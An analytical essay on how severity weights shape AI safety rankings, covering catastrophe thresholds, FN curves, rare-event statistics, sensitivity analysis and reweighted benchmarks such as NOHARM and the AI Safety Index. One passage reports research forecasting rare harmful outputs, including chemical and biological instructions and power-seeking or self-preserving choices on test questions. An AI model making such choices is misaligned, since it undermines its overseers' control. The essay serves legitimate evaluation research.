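Thresholds have a practical advantage when nobody can defend a precise weight. People who can't agree whether a pandemic is as bad as a billion rude answers or a trillion can still agree that a model shouldn't help cause a pandemic. A threshold is also harder to erode gradually, because small benefits are not added up and weighed against the danger.

But a threshold implies rather strange weights. Catastrophic risk below the limit has no weight, and risk just above it outweighs any amount of other harm. Suppose the limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster per year. A model at 0.9 in 10,000 ties with one at 0.01 in 10,000, so minor harms decide which ranks higher, even though the first is 90 times as likely to cause the disaster. A model at 1.1 in 10,000 fails regardless of its benefits.

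Someone also has to choose the limit. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would exclude more models or require more expensive protections, and the people setting it have to judge whether the extra safety is worth that. They face the same trade-off between disasters and ordinary benefits, but they settle it once, in advance, rather than for every comparison.

### Should a disaster count more than proportionally?

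The simplest expected-harm score weights a disaster in proportion to its size, so one accident with 100 deaths counts as much as 100 accidents with one death each. Some safety engineers give the single large accident more weight.

They often work with an FN curve, which shows how likely an accident is to kill at least *n* people in a year, for each value of *n*. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of a textbook from a Dutch technical university, gives the general formula for a limit on that curve:

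yearly probability of an accident with at least *n* deaths ≤ C ÷ n^α

C is the highest acceptable probability of an accident with at least one death, and α is the slope. A slope of 1 is risk neutral, so an accident with 10 times as many deaths has to be 10 times less likely. With a slope of 2 it has to be 100 times less likely. The Netherlands uses C = 1 in 1,000 and a slope of 2 for hazardous industrial sites:

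| Deaths in one accident | Limit with slope 1 | Limit with slope 2 (Dutch) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Read as severity weights, the Dutch limits make an accident with 100 deaths about as bad as 10,000 accidents with one death each. Local authorities can accept a site that exceeds the limits if they justify the decision, and they must also justify accepting a site that falls below them.

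Another Dutch proposal, for a national limit, adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths. A 1% yearly chance of one death and a 0.01% chance of 100 deaths both come to 0.01 expected deaths. Their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1, so the totals are about 0.3 and 3, and the larger accident counts roughly 10 times as much. (TU Delft gives nearly equal standard deviations for the two, but its formula leaves out a square.)

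There is only weak evidence for the textbook's justification for extra weight, which is that the public dislikes large accidents. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews studies in which people chose between risks with the same expected number of deaths. Of the 19 results it lists, 13 show people preferring the option with a chance of many deaths at once, 3 show the opposite and 3 are mixed. One of the exceptions is *Equity and Public Risk* (1982), in which most people were averse to catastrophe. People's choices also depend heavily on wording. In a question about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78% chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, and 72% chose the certain outcome when the same options mentioned lives saved. These choices were hypothetical and mostly involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are of little use for judging attitudes to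 a disaster that kills millions.

The better argument is that very large disasters have consequences beyond the deaths. Rheinberger and Treich describe an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with 200 certain deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but 200 million is about two-thirds of the US population. Sunstein argues that losing that many people would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. This is plausible because the survivors might not be able to keep hospitals, farms or a government running.

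Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, reject making social cost depend on the number of deaths, however steeply it rises, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. A small accident may reveal a flaw that exists in hundreds of other places, while a much larger one may have a cause that won't recur. The same is true of AI incidents. If a chatbot helps one person make a poison that kills nobody, a weight based on deaths would be zero, even if the same prompt works for every other user.

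Simultaneous deaths can be worse than separate ones or better, so a single slope can't be right for every case. Rheinberger and Treich give an example of each. The US president and vice president don't fly together, because losing both would leave the country without its two most senior leaders. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should fly together if one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which. Each person's chance of dying is the same either way, but flying together nearly eliminates the chance that some will have to mourn the others.

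Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also moved away from giving large accidents extra weight. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors of major chemical sites to rely on the expected number of deaths, because research had questioned the use of explicit extra weight. HSE instead showed caution by requiring companies to pay for a safety measure unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of 10 times the benefit for risks close to intolerable. This requirement gives safety more weight relative to money but still counts each death equally, whatever the size of the accident.

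Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that limits on FN curves are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They prefer minimising expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. The Dutch limits illustrate their objection. If the only possible accident at one plant kills 10 people and has a yearly probability of 1.1 in 100,000, that plant is over the limit. A second plant exactly at the limit for every number of deaths up to 1,000 is acceptable, even though its expected number of deaths is about 15 times as high. If we square the deaths in each accident, as a slope of 2 might suggest, the second plant is still about 12 times as bad.

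For AI rankings, I think this means weights should start out proportional to the harm. The case for more than proportional weight is strong when a disaster would be large enough to damage a society's ability to recover, but it is better to count that damage explicitly than to choose an exponent. An exponent of 2 would also give a 100-death accident 100 times its proportional weight, which is much harder to justify.

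### When a tiny probability decides everything

Even proportional weights can be so large that a poorly known probability determines the whole ranking. If a death counts as much as 333 minor injuries, as in the American road figures, a disaster that kills 30 million people has a weight of about 10 billion. Suppose models A and B each have a million conversations a day. At the rates in the earlier example, A causes 20,000 more minor harms than B every day, or 7.3 million a year. Ignoring the severe harms, of which B causes more, A is still the better choice if the yearly probability of the disaster is lower with A than with B by more than about 1 in 1,400.

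An expert who thinks the difference is 1 in 1,000 would choose A, and one who thinks it is 1 in 10,000 would choose B. No test of the two models could directly settle which estimate is right. Someone who imagines a disaster 10 times as large would get the same result with a tenth of the probability, so the ranking might depend on who can imagine the worst disaster.

The economist Martin Weitzman found an extreme version of this problem in work on climate change. As Rheinberger and Treich explain, he argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't assess "fat-tailed" risks, where the probability of larger losses falls slowly. If it falls slowly enough compared with how fast the harm grows, the expected harm has no upper limit. Antony Millner responded with a framework that reduces the contribution of catastrophes. A simple version would be a maximum weight. A maximum of 10 million deaths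 would keep the largest imaginable disaster from dominating the expected harm, but it would also give a disaster that kills 30 million people the same weight as one that kills 10 million.

Another answer is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This is reasonable for everyday decisions but risky for AI models, because they have so many conversations. At a million conversations a day, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster per conversation means one expected disaster about every three years. A cut-off therefore has to apply to the total over all conversations, and even then several developers could each be just below it while their combined risk is above it.

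One could also accept the result. If the probability and the weight are both right, a disaster that dominates the sum should dominate it, and an uncertain probability should be estimated better. Sunstein worries about the opposite mistake, that people neglect unlikely disasters altogether. I think the argument for accepting the result is right, but it doesn't help much when estimates differ by a factor of 10 and nobody knows how to narrow the gap.

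When comparing models, only the difference in probability matters. If two models are equally likely to contribute to a pandemic, the other harms decide the ranking, no matter how large the pandemic's weight is. An evaluator who wants pandemic risk to decide the ranking needs evidence that one model is more dangerous, such as better performance on tasks involved in making a pathogen. The evaluator can then report the break-even difference, 1 in 1,400 per year in this example, and let readers judge whether the real difference is likely to be larger.

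### Too few events to rank on

If a model never fails in *n* independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/n.

If 10,000 test conversations produce no severe harms, the upper limit on the rate of severe harm is 3 in 10,000. With a severity weight of 1,000, the severe harms that the test can't rule out could add 3,000 points to the model's score, 10 times as much as 300 minor harms. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million conversations without a severe harm.

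A few observed failures don't help as much as one might hope. Let's treat the counts for A and B as Poisson, the standard assumption for rare independent events, under which the variance of a count is roughly the count itself. A severity weight *w* multiplies the variance of the severe count by w². The difference between the models' scores then has a standard error of

√(300 + 100 + w² × (1 + 5))

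| Weight on a severe harm | Safer model | Difference in score | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | 188 | 21 | 8.8 |
| 24 | B | 104 | 62 | 1.7 |
| 333 | A | 1,132 | 816 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | A | 3,800 | 2,450 | 1.6 |

At weight 3, the ranking depends mostly on 400 minor harms, and the difference is about 9 standard errors, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it. At weight 1,000, the ranking depends almost entirely on six severe harms, and the difference is about 1.6 standard errors. Raising the weight further never brings the difference above 4/√6, or about 1.63, standard errors.

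Six events are also too few for standard errors to be very accurate. If the two models had the same rate of severe harm, six events would split 5 to 1 or more unevenly about 22% of the time. So at a weight of 1,000, A's 3,800-point lead is weak evidence, even though it looks large.

More testing helps, but slowly. With a weight of 1,000 and the same rates, the difference would reach two standard errors after about 17,000 conversations with each model. If severe harms were 100 times rarer but had 100 times the weight, it would take about 1.7 million conversations with each.

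Giving rare catastrophes a low weight produces a precise ranking that mostly ignores the harms people worry about most, while a high weight produces a ranking that might reverse if someone repeated the test. The weight should reflect how bad the harm is, even if the ranking becomes less precise. That imprecision is a reason to report a tie when the data can't separate the models.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

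Researchers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this to forecast failures among far more prompts than they had tested. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that the model refuses in one test might still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability.

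They measure the elicitation probability of, say, 1,000 prompts and take the 10 highest. The highest is an estimate for the one-in-1,000 prompt, and the tenth highest for the one-in-100 prompt. They assume that the logarithm of these probabilities follows a power law as the number of prompts grows, so they fit a line to the 10 points on suitable scales and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

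For example, suppose the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the one-in-10,000 prompt has a probability of 10⁻², and the one-in-100,000 prompt has about 10%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably record no failures, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would include one that produces a failure about every tenth time.

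The total risk can also be high when many prompts are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but misses other harmful answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the most effective of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were.

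The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The method did better than fitting a log-normal distribution to all the prompts, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true probability less often (34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal), so it was less likely to give false reassurance.

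In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a keyword for the substance. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts were also fairly accurate for power-seeking and self-preserving choices, though only on artificial multiple-choice questions.

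Jones and colleagues tested gaps of up to three orders of magnitude between test and deployment. Deployed models answer billions of prompts a day, and going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion spans six. They expect the method to extend that far but haven't tested it. They also assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones, but someone trying to misuse a model will look for prompts the evaluators didn't think of.

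Later work needs fewer samples to estimate the probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which means drawing from a distribution where harmful answers are more common and then correcting for how much more common they are. With 500 samples it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas plain sampling would need 10,000 answers to produce one failure on average. The researchers also used estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to reliably predict the risk from the other 70%. But this extrapolates by only a little more than a factor of two, and the set consisted of 25 paraphrases each of 309 prompts.

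*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method closer to what a ranking needs. It estimates the probability of a severe response over an explicitly defined distribution of prompts, so different models can be tested on the same distribution. It also works on commercial models that outsiders can't inspect. The researchers tried it on 10 open models and several commercial ones. Its estimates closely matched those from direct sampling where the researchers could do both, but they don't claim it is accurate for much rarer behaviour.

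Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on a task related to ranking models by safety, which was choosing which of two models would write more effective attack prompts for a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100. If safety comparisons are similar, forecasts could help identify a model that is far more dangerous than the others, but they would be poor at ordering models whose risks differ by a factor of two or three. A heavy severity weight would then multiply the forecasting error as well as the harm.

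## Testing how far a ranking depends on its weights

Anyone with the underlying counts can check whether a ranking depends on its severity weights, even though nobody can prove that a severe harm counts as much as 24 minor ones rather than 50. This kind of check is called sensitivity analysis, and it means recomputing a result under other defensible choices to see whether it changes. Most of the theory comes from work on composite indices, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income into one score per country. A safety score that adds up different harms is also a composite index, so the same methods apply.

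*Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposes that people building an index that ranks countries should vary their doubtful choices, see how much the ranking changes, and work out which choices cause the changes. For an AI safety ranking, the doubtful choices include the weights, the questions and the grader.

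### Measuring how much a ranking changes

The four models from the first section have these weighted totals at different severity weights, where a minor harm has weight 1:

| Model | Minor harms | Severe harms | Weight 3 | Weight 24 | Weight 100 | Weight 333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 1 | 303 | 324 | 400 | 633 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 115 | 220 | 600 | 1,765 |
| C | 80 | 4 | 92 | 176 | 480 | 1,412 |
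| D | 103 | 2 | 109 | 151 | 303 | 769 |
| Safest to least safe | | | C, D, B, A | D, C, B, A | D, A, C, B | A, D, C, B |

To calculate Kendall's tau for two of these orderings, compare them one pair of models at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Four models make six pairs. The rankings at weights 3 and 24 differ only in the order of C and D, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. From weight 3 to weight 333, four of the six pairs reverse, so tau is (2 − 4) ÷ 6, or −0.33. The share of reversed pairs is always (1 − tau) ÷ 2, so a tau of 0.9 means that 5% of pairs are reversed.

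Tau counts every pair of models equally, so swapping the two safest models lowers it as much as swapping the two least safe, although a buyer probably cares only about the first swap. Some studies instead report Spearman's correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1 but depends on how many places each model moves.

### Changing one weight at a time

The simplest test is to vary one weight and hold the others fixed. With only two severity levels, this covers every case. As the severe weight rises from just above 1, the order of the four models changes at 11.5, 50, about 73 and 197, each the break-even weight for one pair of models.

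With three or more severity levels, changing one weight at a time can miss reversals that need two changes at once. Suppose model E has 200 more mild failures than model F, while F has 10 more moderate failures and 3 more severe ones. With weights of 1, 5 and 20, F is ahead by 90 points. Doubling the moderate weight leaves F ahead by 40, and doubling the severe weight leaves it ahead by 30. Doubling both puts E ahead by 20. Someone who thinks the original weights are too low for moderate and severe failures would therefore prefer E, but doubling one weight at a time would not reveal this reversal.

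### Drawing weights at random

A computer can test many combinations of weights by drawing thousands of random sets and recomputing the ranking for each. The result is usually a percentage, such as the share of sets in which the leader stays first.

That percentage depends on how the analyst draws the weights. For the four models, an analyst could draw severe weights evenly from the range 1 to 333, which makes a weight between 100 and 200 as likely as one between 200 and 300. Drawing evenly on a logarithmic scale instead makes a weight between 1 and 10 as likely as one between 10 and 100.

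| Safest model | Even draws | Logarithmic draws |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 9% |
| C | 3% | 42% |
| D | 56% | 49% |

Both analysts could say that they tried every weight from 1 to 333. The logarithmic scale seems more natural for severity, because people disagree about how many times worse one harm is than another. Even on that scale, the 49% describes only the draws, not the probability that D is the safest model.

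When there are many categories, researchers often draw random weights from the Dirichlet distribution, which produces shares that add up to 100%. A flat Dirichlet distribution treats all categories alike. That makes sense for school subjects, but with one severe and one minor level of harm, it would give the severe harm the lower weight in half of the draws. An analyst working with severity levels should discard those draws.

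### Finding the pairs that never reverse

A ranking can also be tested without assigning probabilities to the weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, call a comparison robust if it holds for every set of weights in a stated range. The result is a partial ranking, in which some pairs have a definite order and others are left open.

A weighted total changes in a straight line as a weight changes, so a model that is ahead of another at both ends of a weight's range is ahead everywhere in between. If the moderate and severe weights each have their own range, checking the four combinations of their lowest and highest values is enough.

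When the weight can range from 3 to 100, three of the six comparisons between the four models are robust: C is safer than B, and D is safer than both A and B. The other three depend on the weight. Narrowing the range to 12–49 makes all six robust, while widening it to 3–333 leaves only two robust.

Someone still has to set the range of weights. Seth and McGillivray assume that people have reached a consensus on the lowest and highest acceptable weight for each component, and they apply this to changes in countries' Human Development Index over time. Agreeing on a range is much easier than agreeing on a single weight. People who disagree about whether a severe medical error is as bad as 20 mild ones or 200 might still agree that it's worse than 5 mild ones. For catastrophes, however, the acceptable range could span a factor of a million, and then the only comparisons that hold across the whole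 range would be those that hardly depend on the weight.

### Stated weights and actual influence

A range of weights can also be narrower than it looks, because a category's weight is not the same as its influence on the ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) measures influence as the share of the variation in the final score that a single component accounts for. It applies this measure to six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and finds that in many cases a component's stated importance differs greatly from its influence.

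One reason is that components vary by different amounts. Suppose models' failure rates on insults typically differ by 10 percentage points and their rates on self-harm by 1 point, and the two are unrelated. With equal weights, insults account for 99% of the variance in the score.

Raising the weight on self-harm would fix that, but correlation is harder to deal with. If two categories have a correlation of 0.96 and the score consists entirely of one of them, the other has a weight of zero but still accounts for about 92% of the variation in the score. Paruolo and colleagues found that, because of such correlations, often no set of non-negative weights can produce the stated importance. A developer who says that weapons make up half of a safety score may therefore be wrong about how much they affect the ranking, even if weapons do have half the weight.

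### How NOHARM got its weights

Wu and colleagues chose the weights for NOHARM, their medical benchmark, because the results stayed stable under different weights. The benchmark starts with 100 requests that doctors at Stanford made for specialist advice, 10 for each of 10 specialties. The researchers had eight language models suggest good and bad ways of managing each case, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and reduced the suggestions to 4,249 distinct actions.

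A panel of 29 doctors, 23 of them specialists, then rated the actions. Three doctors rated each one independently on a scale from 1 to 9, considering medical harm to the patient and ignoring cost. Recommending an action rated 1 to 3 is an error, and so is omitting an action rated 7 to 9. The distance from the middle of the scale gives the severity level:

| Rating | Severity level of the error | Weight |
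|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | Severe | 24 |
| 2 or 8 | Moderate | 8 |
| 3 or 7 | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | None (uncertain or equivocal) | 1/3 |

An action counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. Otherwise it drops a level, so one doctor's disagreement can reduce the weight from 24 to 8. Wu and colleagues adopted this rule because they consider severe ratings "inherently noisy", even though the doctors' ratings of clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

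A second set of language models matches each answer to the list of actions. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision (the weighted share of a model's recommendations that are appropriate) and recall (the weighted share of appropriate actions that it recommended). When the two differ a lot, the harmonic mean is close to the lower one.

The weights can reverse the order of two models in a single case. Suppose the appropriate actions are one severe, two moderate and four mild. A model that omits only the severe one has a recall of 20/44, or 45%, while a model that omits all four mild ones has 40/44, or 91%. With equal weights, the first would have 86% and the second 43%.

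The doctors determined the levels, and Wu and colleagues used a computer search to set the ratio of 1:8:24. They ranked the models under a grid of weights and used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with those at neighbouring grid points. They looked for a region where neighbouring rankings agreed closely, and took the lowest weights with a tau of 0.95. For 24 systems, the number in their main analysis, a tau of 0.95 would mean that about 7 of the 276 pairs were reversed.

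Choosing the lowest weights at which the ranking is stable is sensible for two reasons. A ranking that changes with every small adjustment would be hard to defend, and keeping the weights low limits the influence of the noisy severe ratings.

### Why stability doesn't show that the weights are right

The trouble is that a ranking can be stable for reasons unrelated to how bad the harms are. Applying a similar search to the four models, with a grid that doubles the severe weight at each step, gives the following:

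| Severe weight | Safest to least safe | Average tau with the two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | C, D, B, A | 1 |
| 8 | C, D, B, A | 0.83 |
| 16 | D, C, B, A | 0.83 |
| 32 | D, C, B, A | 0.83 |
| 64 | D, C, A, B | 0.67 |
| 128 | D, A, C, B | 0.67 |
| 256 | A, D, C, B | 0.83 |
| 512 | A, D, C, B | 1 |
| 1,024 | A, D, C, B | 1 |

At the lowest stable weight, 4, C ranks as the safest model and A as the least safe. A weight of 512 is just as stable, but it ranks A as the safest. The tau between these two perfectly stable rankings is −0.33.

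The ranking is guaranteed to be stable at the top of the range. As the severe weight rises, minor harms matter less and less, until the severe counts alone determine the order. Every weight above 197 gives the same ranking, so a weight of a million would pass the test just as 512 does.

NOHARM's precision and recall would likewise depend almost entirely on the severe actions if the severe weight were high enough, and neighbouring weights would then produce nearly identical rankings. Whether 24 is close to that point depends on how many actions there are at each level. If mild actions were 24 times as common as severe ones, the two levels would still contribute equally.

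The spacing of the grid matters too. Raising a weight from 2 to 3 increases it by 50%, while raising it from 24 to 25 increases it by about 4%. If the steps are a fixed size, high weights will look more stable than low ones for that reason alone.

Agreement between rankings at neighbouring weights is also weak evidence that rankings agree when the weights are far apart. If each step reverses a different 2.5% of pairs, tau between neighbouring rankings is always 0.95, but after ten steps a quarter of all pairs have reversed and tau between the first and last rankings is 0.5. A more informative test would compare the ranking at 1:8:24 with the rankings at, say, 1:2:4 and 1:30:300, and list the pairs that change order.

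A doctor might well find 1:8:24 reasonable, and none of this shows that it is a bad choice. But the argument for it has to come from a judgement about patients. The search can only show that small changes to the weights don't affect the ranking much.

Wu and colleagues report two other checks. Penalising long answers left the order almost unchanged, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99. Excluding whole categories of action, such as drugs or referrals, didn't broadly change the rankings either. Excluding a category sets its weight to zero, a larger change than one step on a grid. This check provides good evidence that no single kind of medical action determines the rankings, but it doesn't test the weights on severity levels.

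### Image models: almost no change

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) tests 11 methods for stopping image generators from producing nudity, violence and similar content. It scores each method on safety, how well the images match the prompt, image quality, and whether the safety survives later training on harmless images. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these four scores. The weights in this mean trade safety against usefulness, so they aren't severity weights, but how far the ranking depends on them can be tested in the same way.

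The researchers tried doubling the weight on safety, doubling the weight on robustness to later training, and tripling the weight on robustness. The top three methods stayed the same each time. The Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 1 in the first two cases and 0.991 in the third, which for 11 methods means that one neighbouring pair changed places. Recomputing the scores shows that the pair was MACE and SalUn, in fifth and sixth place.

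The leading method, RECE, stays ahead of the runner-up, UCE, under a wide range of weights because it scores better on everything except matching the prompt, where UCE is only slightly better. UCE would overtake it only if matching the prompt had about 17 times the weight of each of the other scores.

However, Alam and colleagues tested a narrow range, and showed only that the ranking is robust to weights up to 3. RECE's safety score is 0.938, and MACE's is 0.996. On the published scores for general training data, MACE moves into first place once safety has about 10 times the weight of each other score. It is debatable whether safety should matter that much relative to image quality, but a factor of 10 is modest by the standards of severity weights.

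### Building regulations: errors spread evenly

In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) wrote 150 questions about British building rules and weighted each by its safety consequences. A wrong answer about the width of an escape stair, for instance, could make a building unsafe for the people in it. Weighting the errors changed the error rate by an average of half a percentage point, which was within the margin of error.

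The weighted error rate minus the unweighted one equals the covariance between weight and error, divided by the average weight. If a system is equally likely to fail on dangerous and trivial questions, the covariance is zero and the two rates are the same, however large the weights are.

The test covered only one question-answering system, so it provides evidence about an error rate, not a ranking. If several systems spread their errors evenly across severity levels, weighting would not change their order. But a system that failed mostly on dangerous questions would move down, and a test of a different system can't rule that out.

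### Capability tests: the leader often changes

Rankings of what models can do have had more thorough tests. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied a public leaderboard that gives 4,576 language models an average score over six tests of skills such as mathematics and following instructions. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights at each of several settings of the Dirichlet distribution and recorded how often the leader changed:

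| Dirichlet setting | Typical deviation from an equal share of 16.7% | Draws in which the leader changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 12% |
| 5 | 7 points | 19% |
| 1 | 14 points | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29 points | 63% |

At the setting of 1, which makes every combination of weights equally likely, 23 models ranked first at least once. The usual leader came 441st in mathematics. It leads because it does fairly well on everything, so its position depends on the weights being nearly equal.

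Dropping a test can change a ranking more than changing the test's weight. Two of the six tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. Dropping MMLU-Pro still affects the overall ranking because it halves the combined influence of the skill that both tests measure. Without it, the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Tau between the rankings with and without MMLU-Pro was 0.946, so two rankings can have a high tau and different leaders. Rankings based on only four of the six tests had a tau of 0.764 to 0.943 with the full ranking, depending on which four were used.

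In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found similar instability within single tests. They reweighted individual questions to account for models' tendency to get the same ones right, and some models moved by as many as 5 places out of 14.

### Correlated categories and close competitors

These results differ mostly because of how strongly the categories agree and how close the models are.

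With two categories and no ties, one model dominates another exactly when it ranks better in both. The share of pairs where this happens is (1 + tau) ÷ 2, where tau is calculated between the two categories' rankings. If tau between minor and severe harms were 0.6, the order of 80% of pairs would be the same whatever the severity weight. In the four-model example, tau between the minor and severe counts is −0.67, so only one pair in six has an order that doesn't depend on the weight, which is why the ranking was so easy to change.

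In *Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth establish links between robust comparisons, Kendall's tau and the association between components. They examine the Human Development Index and indices of economic freedom and environmental performance.

Sha and Zhao prove a related limit on combined scores. If two tests have a correlation of ρ, no positive weights can give a combined score a correlation above √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2) with both tests. For ρ = 0.96 the limit is 0.99, so a combined score can represent both tests well. For ρ = −0.64 the limit is 0.42, so a combined score cannot represent both well.

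A ranking can depend on its weights even when the tests are correlated, if the competitors are close. All six tests on the leaderboard were positively correlated with one another, but among thousands of models there are always some just behind the leader with slightly different strengths, and a change in weights can move one of them ahead. HALF, the fairness benchmark discussed earlier, is an intermediate case, since its weights reversed only 2 of 28 pairs, both of them neighbours in the ranking.

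Correlation between tests across a whole leaderboard can also make the weights seem less important than they are, because much of it comes from comparing strong models with weak ones. Across all 4,576 models, scores on the mathematics test and on MuSR, a test of reasoning, had a correlation of about 0.5. In a selection of 188 better-known models, it was −0.64. The same could easily happen with safety. Models from careful developers may do better than those from careless ones on every harm, while the two models on a hospital's shortlist have different weaknesses. The hospital's choice would then depend on the weights even if the overall ranking barely did.

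### Reweighting the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks companies rather than models. It gives nine companies letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven independent experts did the grading, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). The areas cover company practices as well as harms, so their weights aren't strictly severity weights. But weighting current harms against existential safety is much like weighting everyday harms against catastrophes.

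The grades convert to points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table shows each company's average with equal weights, then with existential safety as half of the score, and then with current harms as half. The companies are in the order of the published ranking.

| Company | Equal weights | Existential safety half | Current harms half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.05 | 2.61 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
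| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.57 | 1.97 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Fifth | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| Sixth | 0.68 | 0.41 | 1.09 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Eighth | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Ninth | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Giving existential safety more weight doesn't change the order. Six of the nine companies got an F in that area, so their grades there can't separate them. The other three finished in the same order as on the overall index, except that Anthropic and OpenAI tied.

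Putting more weight on current harms reverses the order of three of the 36 pairs of companies, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the equal-weight ranking. Meta, which has a D− for current harms, drops from fourth to sixth, and xAI falls behind the company ranked eighth. Meta loses fourth place when current harms have a little over three times the weight of each other area.

On these letter grades, 31 of the 36 pairs of companies keep their order under any positive weights. No company has a better grade than Anthropic in any area. Outside the top three, only the fifth- and sixth-ranked companies have a better grade than Meta in any area.

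Companies with the same letter grade can have different scores, though. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's overall score as 2.66 and OpenAI's as 2.28. A score of 2.66 is closer to a B− (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives Anthropic's overall grade as C+. Each letter grade therefore seems to cover every score from its own value up to the next grade's, so an F could be anything from 0 to just under 0.7. This could explain why the sixth company comes out ahead of the fifth in the table.

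It also leaves some room for a different leader. Krishan reports that Anthropic leads in five of the six areas, so another company may be slightly ahead in the sixth, despite having the same letter. But the top of this ranking is about as insensitive to weights as one could expect. Even if OpenAI were ahead in the sixth area by 0.4 points, the full width of a letter, that area would need nearly 7 times the weight of each other area to put OpenAI first, assuming the overall score is a plain average.

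### Comparison with the choice of grader and benchmark

Weights are only one source of instability, and for some rankings they may not be the main one.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, which compared the 12 sets of grading instructions described in the first section, also measured how much the failure rates changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each set to grade the same six models' answers to 400 harmful requests, with the same definition of harm throughout. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers still ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording alone caused most of this variation, moving the rate by up to 20 points.

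The rankings moved less than the rates, because stricter instructions tended to raise the rates of most models together. The average tau between two sets of instructions was 0.89, or slightly less than one reversed pair in 15. When three different models did the grading, the average fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs in 15. That experiment gave different instructions to different graders, so it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the graders rather than the instructions.

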